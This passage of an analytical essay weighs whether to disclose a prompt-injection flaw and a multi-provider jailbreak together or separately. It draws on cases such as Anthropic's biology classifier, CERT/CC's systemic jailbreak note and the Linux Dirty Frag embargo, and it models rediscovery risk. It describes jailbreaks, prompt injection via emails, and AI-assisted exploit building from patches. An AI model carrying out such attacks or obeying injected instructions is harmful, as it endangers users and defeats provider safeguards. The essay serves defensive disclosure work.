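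The exact defence time is unclear because Anthropic doesn't say when it received Amazon's report or when it finished the classifier. If Amazon's researchers found the technique after the release, the classifier took at most 21 days, counting to the announcement on 30 June. It may have taken far less, since the model's return also depended on the government. If making the model unavailable counts as a defence, one was in place on 12 June, when nobody could use it.

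The 99% figure covers one technique, and attackers can retry. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The true rate may be well below 1%. Anthropic can also block an account that keeps trying, which is one reason to pair a classifier with monitoring.

A later update to the same model suggests that a provider can put up a blunt defence quickly and then need weeks to make it tolerable. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, describes "several weeks" of rewriting the classifier's rules, consulting experts, producing new training data, retraining the classifier and checking the result. Anthropic says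 this cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. The update was meant to reduce false alarms rather than close a jailbreak, so it is only a rough guide to how long a jailbreak fix takes. When a provider asks for 60 days, the finder should ask whether it needs the time to put up a first defence or to reduce false alarms.

### How quickly providers can fix a jailbreak

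Google says that fixing jailbreaks and similar problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote and dispute this, pointing to methods that block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested a method of this kind. They gave the defender one successful example of each of six known jailbreak strategies. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations per strategy, aimed at a range of harmful requests. The researchers trained a classifier on these imitations and on harmless conversations, and set its threshold to keep refusals of harmless requests close to their earlier level.

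The success rate of attacks using the six strategies then fell by a factor of more than 240. The researchers also tried variants that the classifier had not seen, to simulate attackers who adapt, and the success rate for those fell by a factor of more than 15. Using the imitations lowered the success rate across both sets from about 12% to about 1.3%.

These are strong results for a defence built from so little, but the experiment measured success rates, not how many days a defence takes. A company also has to confirm the report, test the classifier on its own traffic and release it. The researchers chose the variants in advance, whereas real attackers can study a new classifier and look for its weaknesses, as Peng and colleagues note. The target models also date from 2024.

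The Fable 5 case is more recent evidence that a company can block one technique within about three weeks. It is weaker evidence about blocking a class of techniques, because Anthropic's 99% figure refers to the technique in Amazon's report, and Anthropic gives no figure for variants. In Peng's experiment, performance dropped on variants.

Recent evidence also supports Google's position. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and its severity scale allows for jailbreaks with no foreseeable defence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave themselves report that testers found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that got the model to help with cyberattacks, so even the newest models are still vulnerable.

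On this evidence, a finder who reports one technique can reasonably expect a first defence within weeks, and the need for "long-term efforts" is a poor reason to leave the report unanswered. Nobody has shown that every technique can be defended against that quickly, and flaw B calls for particular caution.

 

Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response may not be enough when a single harmful answer, such as instructions for a weapon, can do great damage, because the harm comes before anyone has an example to learn from.

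Google's bounty programme would probably treat the two flaws differently. It excludes prompt injections and jailbreaks, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, but pays for attacks that leak sensitive data without the user's approval, as flaw A does. Flaw B would have to be reported through the feedback buttons in Google's products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and found no acknowledgement of receipt and no way to describe a technique rather than a particular answer. Without an acknowledgement, a finder can't be sure that the defence time has started.

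### Open weights

The discussion so far applies to providers that run their models on their own servers. Some developers instead release a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, for anyone to download. The developer can publish a safer version later, but it can't delete existing copies or make people switch. *Adversarial Machine Learning* noted a milder form of this problem in 2020: Microsoft could suspend its chatbot Tay, but a company may be unable to suspend a system that runs on other people's devices.

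Whether a filter protects a copy of an open model depends on who runs the copy. A business that uses the model in an email assistant wants protection from prompt injection, so it will probably install a filter once it hears of one. With a jailbreak, the person running the copy may be the attacker, who has no reason to install a filter. Two of the three models that Peng's team defended, one from Meta's Llama family and one from Mistral, have open weights, and the classifier protected them only because the researchers kept it on.

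If a jailbreak affects a model whose weights have been released, there will never be a date by which every existing copy is defended. An embargo can still give companies that host the model time to add classifiers, and give the developer time to improve its next release. But if one of the six models with flaw B has open weights, a finder who promises to publish only "once everyone has a defence" will never be able to publish. The finder needs a different end point, such as the day the companies hosting the model are ready.

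### One flaw, several defence times

Providers that run their own models can still take very different lengths of time to defend against the same flaw. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a side-channel attack, which infers private information from by-products of a system's operation, such as the timing of its traffic. The researchers told 28 providers about it in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had defences in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to act, and several never responded to repeated attempts to reach them. The researchers published in November, about five months after the first reports.

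The researchers say they delayed publication to give "willing vendors" enough time. This is a more practical test than waiting for every provider, because some still have not fixed the flaw. Microsoft rated the risk as moderate and deployed fixes, while some others gave reasons for doing nothing, so part of the variation came from different judgements about whether the flaw was worth fixing.

Flaw B's 120 days are likewise only the slowest provider's time, and the other five might have finished by day 40. A joint date has to wait for the slowest provider, whose time tends to be longer in a larger group. If each provider independently has a 90% chance of being ready by day 60, the chance that all six are ready by then is 0.9⁶, or 53%. For a group of 28, it is about 5%. Real providers aren't independent, since they can share a defence or hold each other up, but the finder should expect at least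 one to be late in any large group.

Differences between industries also matter. In 2021 Nicholas Boucher, Ross Anderson and colleagues disclosed two related attacks that exploited how text is encoded. With Trojan Source, human reviewers saw different program code from what was processed by the compiler, the tool that translates code for the computer. Bad Characters used similar tricks to mislead systems that process human language. In *Talking Trojan*, Boucher and Anderson (2022) used the two disclosures as a natural experiment in how suppliers respond.

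The researchers told 19 suppliers of software development tools about Trojan Source and four suppliers of large language-processing systems about Bad Characters. They reported on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper that most of the development teams acted, some after prodding. Of the four language suppliers, only Google had done anything when the researchers gave a talk in 2022, though they later heard that Microsoft was working on a fix. The Record's *New Trojan Source attack impacts compilers for most programming languages* put the embargo at 99 days, and on the day it ended the Rust language team had released its fix while other fixes were still to come.

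Boucher and Anderson suggest several explanations for the gap. Data scientists may have a different attitude to security from programmers, large models cost more to rebuild and test, and the press took less interest in attacks on them. The comparison doesn't show how much each of these contributed. Suppliers could in principle clean up suspicious characters before the model read them, without retraining it, so the cost of rebuilding models is probably not the whole explanation.

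Four suppliers are also very few, and the market has changed since 2022. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, still cite the episode as a sign of how hard it is to get AI companies to respond. They found that 65% of policies mentioning AI included some commitment about service, compared with 31% of those that didn't. This is encouraging, but a written commitment doesn't guarantee a quick repair.

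Providers may finish even further apart if the finder takes longer to reach some of them than others. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Talking Trojan* (2022) recounts that one supplier wanted reports through a web form, another through an outside bounty platform, others by email, and the maintainers of some operating systems through a particular encrypted mailing list. If the finder takes three weeks longer to reach the right person at one company, that company will finish three weeks later even if it works as fast as the rest.

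### The fast vendor and the slow vendor

CERT/CC's *Response Pacing and Synchronization* describes the resulting dilemma for ordinary software. A vendor whose patch is ready wants to release it, because its customers shouldn't stay vulnerable while another vendor catches up. The slower vendor can reply that its own customers shouldn't face extra risk because another vendor released first. CERT/CC finds the arguments equally strong and says there is "no single right answer". It advises everyone to keep talking, avoid surprises and plan for a leak.

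It does offer a reason for the fast vendor to wait, drawn from Robert Axelrod's work on cooperation in repeated games. The same vendors will be involved in later cases, and the one that is fast now may be slow then. A vendor that repeatedly releases early will probably find that coordinators leave it out of later cases. Coordinators sometimes don't notify a vendor at all if they can't trust it to cooperate.

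The argument from repetition should apply well to AI, because a few large developers are likely to share many flaws. The penalty suits AI less well, because withholding a jailbreak from an uncooperative provider also puts at risk people who have never used that provider's model.

A vendor that can fix the flaw quickly has less reason to object to waiting if it runs its own model, because it can protect its customers during the embargo and delay only the announcement.

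For a jailbreak, early protection at one provider also achieves less than it does for a prompt injection. A company that stops a prompt injection makes its own users safer whatever its competitors do, but if it stops a jailbreak, an attacker who wants help with a weapon can move to another model where the same technique still works. If the six models with flaw B are about equally capable, the public gets little protection until the last provider has finished, which is the best reason to treat 120 days as the defence time for the whole flaw. That reason largely doesn't apply if the slowest provider's model is much weaker than the others.

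CERT/CC's dilemma concerns one flaw in two companies' products and doesn't automatically extend to two flaws. Unless the flaws are linked, publishing flaw A on day 14 puts nobody at greater risk from flaw B, so the slow vendor's argument for waiting is a good one among the six providers with flaw B but doesn't justify delaying flaw A.

### Exceptions for slow fixes

The new fixed deadlines for software allow exceptions for some slow repairs. Project Zero has occasionally given extra time for hardware, including for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, and will continue to do so, according to Help Net Security. Project Zero still wants vendors to plan for sudden disclosure, with protections other than patches where necessary. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic will agree a timeline with the vendor for software that is hard to deploy, such as software in critical infrastructure.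 It will do the same for flaws that require a change to a specification or to an RFC, one of the documents that define how the internet works.

Changes to standards are slow because many organisations have to agree before each can alter its own product. Boucher (2023) reports that Trojan Source led Unicode, which maintains the standard for encoding text, to convene experts to advise on handling international text in source code.

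Neither team's listed exceptions cover AI models, so a finder can apply them to jailbreaks only by analogy. Open weights resemble hardware because the maker can't change what it has already distributed. A jailbreak that works on six companies' models resembles a flaw in a standard because many parties have to act, though each company can add a classifier without the others' consent. A hosted model with a classifier doesn't closely resemble either case. Its provider should have to explain why the repair is slow before it gets more time. Needing to retrain the model would be a better reason than having a long queue of other work.

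Any extension also needs a test for when the work is done. Under its old policy, Project Zero sometimes argued with a vendor several times over one report about whether the flaw was fixed. The team expects this to become even harder to judge because vendors have begun to use measures such as temporarily disabling part of a program. Finders and providers are likely to have the same argument about jailbreaks, since a classifier may stop 99% of attempts with the reported technique and far fewer with a variant. They can avoid some of these disputes by agreeing at the start which variants the defence must stop, and how often.

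## The arguments for bundling

Defence times alone favour handling flaws A and B separately, but there are other reasons to handle some flaws jointly. Publishing one flaw may expose the other, two cases together may reveal a weakness that neither shows alone, and joint handling may save providers work and get a minor flaw noticed. Nearly all the evidence comes from ordinary software, apart from one CERT/CC note about two jailbreaks, so applying it to AI flaws is an inference.

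### When one flaw gives away another

Suppose knowing about flaw A would help an attacker find flaw B. If the finder publishes A on day 14, an attacker could find B by day 20, a hundred days before the last provider has a defence against it. Holding A back until day 120 prevents this, as long as nobody else finds A or works it out from its fix.

Two disclosures of Linux flaws in spring 2026 illustrate this. In late April a team called Xint Code published Copy Fail, a flaw in the kernel, the core of the operating system. It let an ordinary user take full control of a machine, and The Decoder reports that attackers were using it within days. By 30 April Hyunwoo Kim, an independent researcher, had reported two more flaws, in parts of the kernel's networking code called ESP and RxRPC. Kim says in *Dirty Frag* that Copy Fail motivated him to look further. The ESP flaw does the same kind of damage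 as Copy Fail by a different route, so machines with the known workaround for Copy Fail were still vulnerable.

Kim's two flaws were also linked. The ESP flaw affects most distributions (the packaged versions of Linux that people install), but Ubuntu sometimes blocks it. The RxRPC flaw needs a component that most distributions leave out but Ubuntu loads by default. An attacker with both could take over a machine running any major distribution, so Kim disclosed them together under the name Dirty Frag.

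Kim had a good case for a joint embargo, but the embargo lasted less than a day. According to a timeline from the security site Reconix, proposed patches for the two flaws appeared on a public mailing list on 29 and 30 April. On 7 May Kim gave the details to the distributions' maintainers, under an embargo due to end on 12 May. His timeline, which a forum user quotes in *Dirty Frag Vulnerability Made Public Early* (2026), records an agreement that he would publish the Dirty Frag exploit if a third party published it first. The same day, a third party published an exploit for the ESP flaw alone. The maintainers agreed that Kim should go ahead, and he released both flaws and the exploit that combined them. No distribution had a patch ready, and according to The Decoder, Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

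On 8 May the kernel maintainer Greg KH (2026) wrote that the latest stable kernels fixed the ESP flaw, but no released kernel yet fixed the RxRPC flaw. In a statement dated 15 May in CERT/CC's *Local privilege escalation in Linux Kernel (Dirty Frag)* (2026), the kernel's developers described both as already fixed. The RxRPC flaw was therefore public for between one and eight days before the kernel had a fix, although the outsider had exposed only the ESP flaw.

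The Decoder attributed the collapse to third parties who had independently discovered the same class of flaw. But the third party, SiCk (2026), describes in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* reading the ESP fix in a public code repository, recognising what it repaired and building an exploit from it. SiCk had no contact with anyone in the embargo and didn't know there was one. In iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, SiCk adds that no AI was involved. Kim dates the fix to 5 May, so the exploit followed within about two days. James (2026), a Gentoo developer, thanked SiCk for correcting the record and thought the episode showed how quickly people now turn fixes into exploits.

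The embargo therefore kept Kim's write-up and exploit private, but anyone could read the fixes. That makes it hard to blame the collapse on bundling, though bundling did affect what happened next. If Kim and the maintainers had agreed separate terms for each flaw, the leak would have released only the ESP flaw, and the details of the RxRPC flaw might have stayed private until 12 May.

Kim could reply that details of the RxRPC flaw wouldn't have stayed private for long. The RxRPC patch had been public since 29 April, and anyone who had just seen the ESP exploit had a reason to look for similar ones. Publishing both also let him tell users to switch off both vulnerable components. This is a good defence of what he did, but it depends on the patch being public, so it would not justify disclosing a flaw whose patch outsiders can't see.

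Two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind WordPress and many other websites, leaked together in October 2026. Poireault (2026), in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, reports that the leak came a day before both were due to be disclosed and patched. According to iTnews' *Critical flaws strike PHP as disclosure embargo is broken* (2026), someone posted the two identifiers and the planned date on a discussion site, and within hours a researcher published supposedly full details of both flaws. iTnews could not confirm that the accompanying exploits worked.

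Attackers may now need much less time to work backwards from a fix to an exploit. Himanshu Anand, the researcher who cited the collapsed Linux embargo, used a language model to build a working exploit in 30 minutes from the published code changes for a flaw in React, a widely used web framework. According to The Decoder, such work used to take experienced engineers days. In *The 90 day disclosure policy is dead*, Anand treats this speed as the new normal, but one flaw exploited by one researcher with more than ten years in the field is limited evidence for that. In another case, *An Apple Kernel Bug, Brought to You by Microsoft* (Maine and Dang, 2026) describes using Claude to analyse and reproduce a flaw that Apple had fixed in a macOS update.

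If 30 minutes is close to typical, releasing the fixes for two linked flaws a few days apart gives little protection, because someone who reads the first fix may find the other flaw by that evening. For open-source software, this is a strong reason to release linked fixes on the same day. It is also a reason to keep the patches private until then, which Linux developers did not do with Dirty Frag.

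Most AI providers run their models on their own servers, so outsiders don't see the change when a provider updates a classifier. An attacker may notice that a prompt has stopped working, but this reveals much less than a code patch does. The provider with flaw A can therefore switch on its defence on day 14 with little risk of exposing B, even if the two flaws are linked, and might have to delay only the publication of A. This doesn't apply to open-source agents and other AI software that people download, because anyone can compare the old code with the new.

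Whether A and B are linked depends on what the write-up of A would contain. A prompt injection and a jailbreak normally have little in common. But if the wording that makes the assistant obey a stranger's email also bypasses models' safeguards, publishing A reveals much of B. A finder who isn't sure could show the draft to a trusted colleague who knows nothing about B and see whether the colleague discovers B.

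The more serious objection is that a finder can only bundle flaws that somebody has already found. Xint Code could not have held Copy Fail back to disclose it with Dirty Frag, because Kim began looking for Dirty Frag only after he learned of Copy Fail. Similarly, in December 2025, researchers trying to bypass the patch for a critical React flaw found two more. The React team (2025) called this pattern common across the industry and gave Log4Shell as another example.

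Related flaws also followed Dirty Frag. According to Kim's analysis, which Solar Designer (2026) posted to a security mailing list, the fix for the ESP flaw accidentally introduced a new flaw called Fragnesia, and the first patch proposed for Fragnesia missed some variants. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* that another flaw followed in October, in code that the Dirty Frag fix had overlooked.

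No joint embargo could have covered this whole family of flaws, since they came to light over six months and some came from repairs to others. The Zero Day Initiative, a Trend Micro programme that reports flaws to vendors, gives each such follow-up its own deadline. Gorenc (2022), in *New Disclosure Timelines for Bugs Resulting from Incomplete Patches*, set these deadlines at 30, 60 or 90 days instead of the usual 120, depending on severity and how well the original patch works. Once the original flaw is public, attackers are already looking for related ones, so keeping a follow-up secret gains defenders less time.

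A link between two flaws therefore justifies disclosing them on the same date only in fairly narrow circumstances. The finder must know of both flaws, the details of one must actually help someone find the other, and the later defence must be close enough that secrecy is likely to last until it is ready.

### A weakness that shows up only across cases

A company that learns of one jailbreak can treat it as an oddity and block it. Two unrelated jailbreaks that both work on nearly every model are harder to dismiss. The argument for presenting them together is that readers learn something from the pair that they wouldn't learn from either alone, and that this helps them defend themselves.

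The closest precedent is CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, published on 25 April 2025, which covers two jailbreaks from different reporters. CERT/CC lists eight services as affected by one, which its reporter named Inception, and all of those except Meta's assistant as affected by the other. It describes the jailbreaks as "of low severity on their own" but says that their systemic nature heightens the risk, because nearly identical wording got past the safeguards of many services.

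Each jailbreak affected at least seven services, so either one alone would have shown that the problem affected more than one company. Disclosing them together also showed that more than one technique could exploit the weakness. This is useful because a provider that had blocked only Inception might have thought it had fixed the problem. But CERT/CC doesn't identify a common cause or suggest a common defence, so a provider reading the note would learn that it had a wider problem but not what to do about it.

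Flaws also don't have to be published together for people to see what they share, so nobody needs to keep one secret to make the comparison possible. Copy Fail and Dirty Frag came from different finders about a week apart. SANS ISC, which monitors internet threats, concluded in its post on Dirty Frag that kernel developers should look more closely at a family of shortcuts for handling data without copying it. VulnCheck later described Copy Fail and its "descendants" in a single article.

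Supporters of bundling can reply that comparing the flaws afterwards may be too late. If the kernel's developers had known about both flaws before either was public, they might have looked for the common weakness before attackers learned of it. This is a good reason to tell a provider about both flaws early and in private, but not to publish them on the same date.

CERT/CC's note also shows how unevenly a single date can treat the companies involved.

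| Companies | Notified in 2025 | Notice before publication | Statement in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 days | DeepSeek only |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 days | None |
| X | 8 April | 17 days | None |

X had about a third as much time as OpenAI. Microsoft has no entry, although Copilot is on both lists of affected services. CERT/CC says that various affected vendors provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak, but the only statement in the note is DeepSeek's. The others may have replied another way or asked CERT/CC not to publish what they said. Outsiders cannot tell which companies had a defence by 25 April.

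DeepSeek's entry conflicts with the rest of the note. The main text lists DeepSeek as affected by both jailbreaks, but its entry gives its status as "Not Affected" for Inception and "Unknown" for the other. In its statement, dated 27 March, DeepSeek accepts that the report describes a "traditional jailbreak attack" but denies that this is an architectural vulnerability. The status therefore probably reflects DeepSeek's view of what counts as a vulnerability rather than a test in which the jailbreak failed. CERT/CC's machine-readable version also lists DeepSeek as "known not affected" for Inception. That version supports only this label and "known affected", so it cannot record that a company accepts the reported behavior but disputes that it is a vulnerability.

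The note is a precedent for publishing two jailbreaks jointly, but it does not show whether either was held back for the other, or for how long. CERT/CC gives one notification date per company, not one per jailbreak, and doesn't say when it received each report. The two reports may have arrived in the same week, or Inception may have been ready to publish for a month before the other report arrived.

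### One negotiation and one fix

Software developers routinely release fixes in groups. In May 2026 Vercel, which develops the web framework Next.js, published a coordinated release covering 13 advisories, including one for a flaw in React, on which Next.js depends. Some were high severity and others moderate, and one completed an earlier, incomplete fix. *PHP 30 July 2026 security releases* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists several unrelated flaws that PHP's developers fixed at the same time in four supported versions.

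Companies bundle fixes because every release takes work that doesn't depend on how many flaws it fixes. Someone has to test the new version, write the announcement and answer questions, and every user has to install it. Call this work *F*, and the work of repairing one flaw *v*. Fixing *n* flaws in separate releases takes *n*(*F* + *v*), while a single release takes *F* + *nv*, which saves (*n* − 1)*F*. With 13 advisories the saving is 12*F*. Neither Vercel nor PHP's developers have published a figure for *F*, so the evidence for the saving is that companies choose to bundle, not that anyone has measured it.

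The React disclosures of December 2025 are a good example of bundling. One researcher reported a source code leak (severity score 5.3) on 3 December, and another reported a way to hang a server (7.5) on 4 December. The React team confirmed both flaws on 6 December, had initial fixes a day later, and published both on 11 December. It notified hosting companies once, and they had temporary protections in place before publication. Bundling appears to have delayed neither disclosure, because both flaws needed about the same time to address.

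But users still had to update more than once. The fix for the server flaw was incomplete, and the team found and patched a missing case the same day. More cases turned up in January and required another round of updates. A grouped release saves users an extra installation only if all its fixes work. If one fix breaks something and a company has to return to the old version, the company loses protection against every flaw in the group.

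Grouping also doesn't save everyone the work of assessing the flaws. Netlify's *Security Update* (2026), the hosting company's response to the Next.js release, covered everything in one notice but assessed each flaw separately, because several did not affect Netlify's platform. Some customers needed an extra update. CERT/CC likewise sent 22 suppliers one notice about Dirty Frag, with a separate status for each of its two flaws. When CERT/CC published its note, 20 of the suppliers had given no status for either flaw.

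Users can do some of the grouping themselves, even when finders publish on different days. SANS ISC advised anyone who had not yet dealt with Copy Fail to handle it together with Dirty Frag, because the steps overlapped.

In all these cases, the people who grouped the fixes were responsible for the software and could see how far along each repair was. A finder who sets a joint date on the day of the report doesn't have that information yet. Vercel could have dropped a late fix from its release and shipped the other twelve, but a finder who has promised several companies a joint date can't easily change it.

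Bundling disclosures of AI flaws saves work when one provider has both flaws and can stop them with the same kind of defence. When Peng and colleagues tested rapid response to jailbreaks, they trained a single classifier on examples of six strategies at once. A company that retrains a classifier this way can check it for wrongly blocked requests once instead of six times. Two jailbreaks reported to the same company in the same month are good candidates for a joint fix.

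Flaws A and B aren't good candidates for a joint fix, even at a company that has both, because filtering hidden instructions out of emails and blocking requests for weapons may be jobs for different teams with different tests. If A's provider is not among the six with flaw B, a joint fix is impossible.

A joint date could make negotiation harder. Six companies that have to agree on a date for flaw B form 15 pairs, any of which might disagree, and adding the company with flaw A makes 21. A coordinator who speaks to each company separately avoids most of this, but still needs a seventh company to agree to a date that has nothing to do with its product. If flaw A is handled separately, the finder needs only one conversation with one provider.

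Too many reports are a more pressing problem for maintainers than too many releases. The developer Greg Dahlman, quoted by iTnews, thinks language models have made flaws much easier to find and report but have helped less with patching. The kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman agreed, and said that different groups report the same issue within the few days it takes to get a fix in. Merging duplicate reports would spare maintainers some of that work, but bundling different flaws wouldn't, because each still needs its own fix.

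### Attention for minor flaws

Someone who has found one serious flaw and one minor one may worry that others will ignore the minor one. Companies rank reports against their other work, and administrators skip updates that look unimportant. If the finder discloses both flaws together, companies and administrators may deal with both.

The React team disclosed a medium-severity source-code leak on the same page as a more severe server flaw, under the heading "Immediate Action Required". One update fixed both, so anyone who updated because of the server flaw was also protected against the leak. But when two flaws need separate fixes, a reader alarmed by one may well install its fix and ignore the other.

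The attention that a group of disclosures attracts also may not go to the flaws that need it. In October 2026 the Zero Day Initiative sent six Linux reports to public mailing lists before all the fixes were ready. Two of the flaws scored 9.0 for severity, but Mascellino called one that scored 7.8 the most immediate concern because it had a public exploit. The last two of the six got a single sentence between them. The security company Sysdig, which analysed the reports, told defenders to set priorities by which components they run, not by score. Six flaws released this way aren't a fair test of planned joint publication, but they suggest that a minor flaw can be as easy to overlook in a group as alone.

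A famous disclosure also attracts attackers, so bundling a minor flaw with it will probably lead more people to try to exploit the minor flaw. According to VulnCheck, more than 300 public exploits followed the disclosure of Copy Fail, most of them written mainly with AI. Many were probably copies or variations, and the count doesn't show how many people used them in attacks.

Finders also benefit from publicity. A paper about two flaws in seven companies' products makes a better conference talk than an advisory about one flaw, and security firms use their findings to help sell their services. Memorable names also attract publicity. On his page about Dirty Frag, Kim acknowledges that it is yet another branded flaw in the "Dirty" series and explains why the name fits.

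Other people notice this interest and sometimes criticize it. On Hacker News, one user quotes another as calling the finders of Copy Fail "overly eager to get their marketing pitch out the door". The remark is no evidence of the finders' motives, and it was a complaint about publishing too early. A finder who wants attention for a joint paper is more likely to publish too late, by holding back a finished disclosure until the more impressive one is ready.

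Wanting credit is legitimate, and unpaid finders may get little else for their work, but it makes a finder a poor judge of whether a minor flaw needs the extra attention. If the assistant with flaw A runs on its provider's servers, readers of a joint paper would have little to do about the flaw, because the provider already knows and users have nothing to install. If A were in an open-source agent that thousands of companies run themselves, attention would help, but the companies would need it on day 14, when the patch comes out, not on day 120.

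Attention can also put pressure on a provider that ignores a report, as SpaceXAI seems to have done with Barton-Cooper's jailbreak. A flaw that six well-known companies share is harder to ignore than one company's problem. But this pressure may not work, since six of the seven companies with entries in CERT/CC's jailbreak note have no public statement in it, even though a respected coordinator had named their products. A provider that has ignored flaw A also has no defence in place, so publishing the details to embarrass it would put its users at risk, whether or not the paper includes flaw B.

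## How bundling can delay the disclosure that is ready

No single publication date suits both flaw A and flaw B. Waiting for B keeps A's details private for 106 days after A's defence is ready. Publishing both on day 14 gives attackers a description of B 106 days before the last of the six affected providers can block it. The harm from waiting depends on whether the shared date delays telling the provider, protecting users, or only giving the public the details.

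### Late notice, late protection and late publication

A provider gets late notice when a finder holds back one report to bundle it with another. Suppose a finder discovers flaw A, spends 30 days writing up flaw B, and then reports both. Nobody at the provider can work on a defence against A during those 30 days, so every later step is delayed by 30 days. The finder may also lose a bounty, because bug-bounty programmes commonly pay only the first person to report a flaw.

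A provider that holds back a working defence, for instance to fix two flaws in one update, leaves users exposed for longer. Publishing the details late does less harm, because the people at risk already have the defence.

In Anthropic's bug-finding programme, many flaws stall between these steps. By 2 November 2026, outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 of the flaws that Claude models found in open-source software, and Anthropic had reported 1,862 of those to maintainers. It had reported another 3,225 without outside confirmation. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the 5,087 reports, and Anthropic knew of 629 patches. Confirmed flaws go unreported partly because Anthropic has limited capacity and partly because it tries not to send maintainers more reports than they can handle. Neither reason applies to a finder with only two flaws to report, one to a single company and the other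 to six.

Some delay in publication is normal for software that users install themselves. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* used to delay publication for 30 days after a patch so that users could update, and Anthropic generally still does this. On that schedule, A's details would come out on day 44, and waiting for B would add 76 days instead of 106. But users of a hosted assistant have nothing to install, so they don't need the 30 days.

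The Whisper Leak disclosure shows that a defence can reach customers before publication. OpenAI and xAI customers had one about three months before the researchers published.

Delaying only A's publication would still keep developers of similar assistants from learning to look for the same flaw, and outside researchers from testing the defence. Some users may also have lost files to an attacker before day 14 and wouldn't know to check, though the provider could tell them privately without describing the technique.

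### The chance that someone else finds flaw A

Suppose other people find flaw A independently of one another, at a constant average rate of *r* per day. The chance that at least one of them finds it during a delay of *t* days is then 1 − exp(−*rt*). The examples use rates of one discovery a year (*r* = 1/365) and one a month (*r* = 1/30), which are illustrative rather than measured.

Waiting for B keeps A private for *W* = 120 − 14 = 106 extra days. The chance that someone else finds A in that time is about 25% at the yearly rate and 97% at the monthly rate.

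Those figures matter less to A's users than whether an attacker finds the flaw before the defence is working. The table counts the days from when the finder discovered A.

| How the finder and provider handle A | Days without a defence | Chance of rediscovery, *r* = 1/365 | Chance of rediscovery, *r* = 1/30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything separate from B | 14 | 4% | 37% |
| Finder delays only the publication | 14 | 4% | 37% |
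| Finder holds the report for 30 days | 44 | 11% | 77% |
| Provider holds the defence until B's is ready | 120 | 28% | 98% |

Delaying only the publication does not increase this risk. But sending the report a month late more than doubles it at either rate, even though a month seems short compared with a 120-day embargo.

If A and B are linked, someone who finds A may go on to find B, so the finder's silence about A protects B only until someone else finds A. Delaying publication by 106 days keeps A secret for an average of (1 − exp(−*rW*))/*r* days, which is about 92 at the yearly rate and 29 at the monthly rate. These estimates are pessimistic, because A stays secret if whoever rediscovers it reports it and agrees to keep quiet.

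Publishing both flaws on day 14 is worse, because attackers then don't have to find B themselves. If five of the six providers finish by day 40, their models are open to a published technique for up to 26 days, and the slowest provider's model is open for 106. Revealing B to everyone who reads the paper is much more dangerous than one more person, who may be friendly, finding it independently. This is true even if the monthly rate is realistic and someone would probably have found B in that time anyway.

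### When waiting for flaw B is worthwhile

Let *p* be the chance that publishing A reveals B before B's defence is ready. Let *H*<sub>B</sub> be the extra harm if that happens, beyond what attackers would have done by finding B for themselves, and let *H*<sub>A</sub> be the harm from delaying A. The finder should wait only if

*p* × *H*<sub>B</sub> > *H*<sub>A</sub>.

In other words, *p* must exceed *H*<sub>A</sub>/*H*<sub>B</sub>. The table uses invented harms in arbitrary units, with A's defence assumed to come out on day 14 in every case.

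| Version of the case | *H*<sub>A</sub> | *H*<sub>B</sub> | Wait only if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| B more severe, A in a hosted assistant | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| B more severe, A in software that users install | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| A more severe, in a hosted assistant | 3 | 40 | 7.5% |
| A more severe, in software that users install | 100 | 40 | Never wait |

For a hosted assistant the threshold is low, which favours bundling the publication. If disclosing A protects almost nobody, even a small risk to B is a good reason to delay publishing A. But if a prompt injection and a jailbreak have nothing in common, *p* is about zero, so the finder should publish A on day 14, even if that does little good.

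Delaying the announcement of A is riskier if A is in an agent that companies download and run, because an administrator who hasn't heard of A may leave the update for weeks and stay vulnerable. The delay also protects B less, because anyone can study the patch. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, describe a patch as "a roadmap to the bug". According to Help Net Security, Project Zero now plans as if attackers needed no time to get from a patch to an exploit. The team calls this assumption reasonable but imperfect, and argues that keeping the details private after a patch can give users a false sense of secrecy. If attackers can learn A from the patch on day 14, the finder's write-up adds little to *p*.

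In the swapped version, where A is the more severe flaw and users have to install its patch, the finder should never wait to publish A. Even if publishing A were certain to reveal B (*p* = 1), the harm from exposing B (40) would be less than the harm from delaying A (100). Swapping the severities changes much less for a hosted assistant. A severe flaw that nobody can exploit any more mainly matters to other developers and past victims, so *H*<sub>A</sub> rises only from 1 to 3.

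However, each day of delay in telling the provider about A does more harm if A is severe, whether the assistant is hosted or downloaded. The finder should report A at once in all four versions.

### What the model leaves out

The least realistic assumption is the constant rate. Anand quotes a post by a triage worker who sees near-identical reports arrive within days once somebody finds a flaw with an AI tool. The formula doesn't fit discoveries that come in bursts like this. The rate can also jump when better tools appear, which a finder who picks a joint date on day 1 can't foresee. Suppose *r* is 1/365 until day 60, then rises to 1/30 because a company releases a model that is much better at finding such flaws. The chance that someone else finds A during the 106-day wait is then 88%, compared with 25% at the constant rate.

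The model also uses the same rate *r* for flaws of any severity, in line with Project Zero's view of discovery. If attackers look harder for severe flaws, the finder should use a higher *r* for the more severe one.

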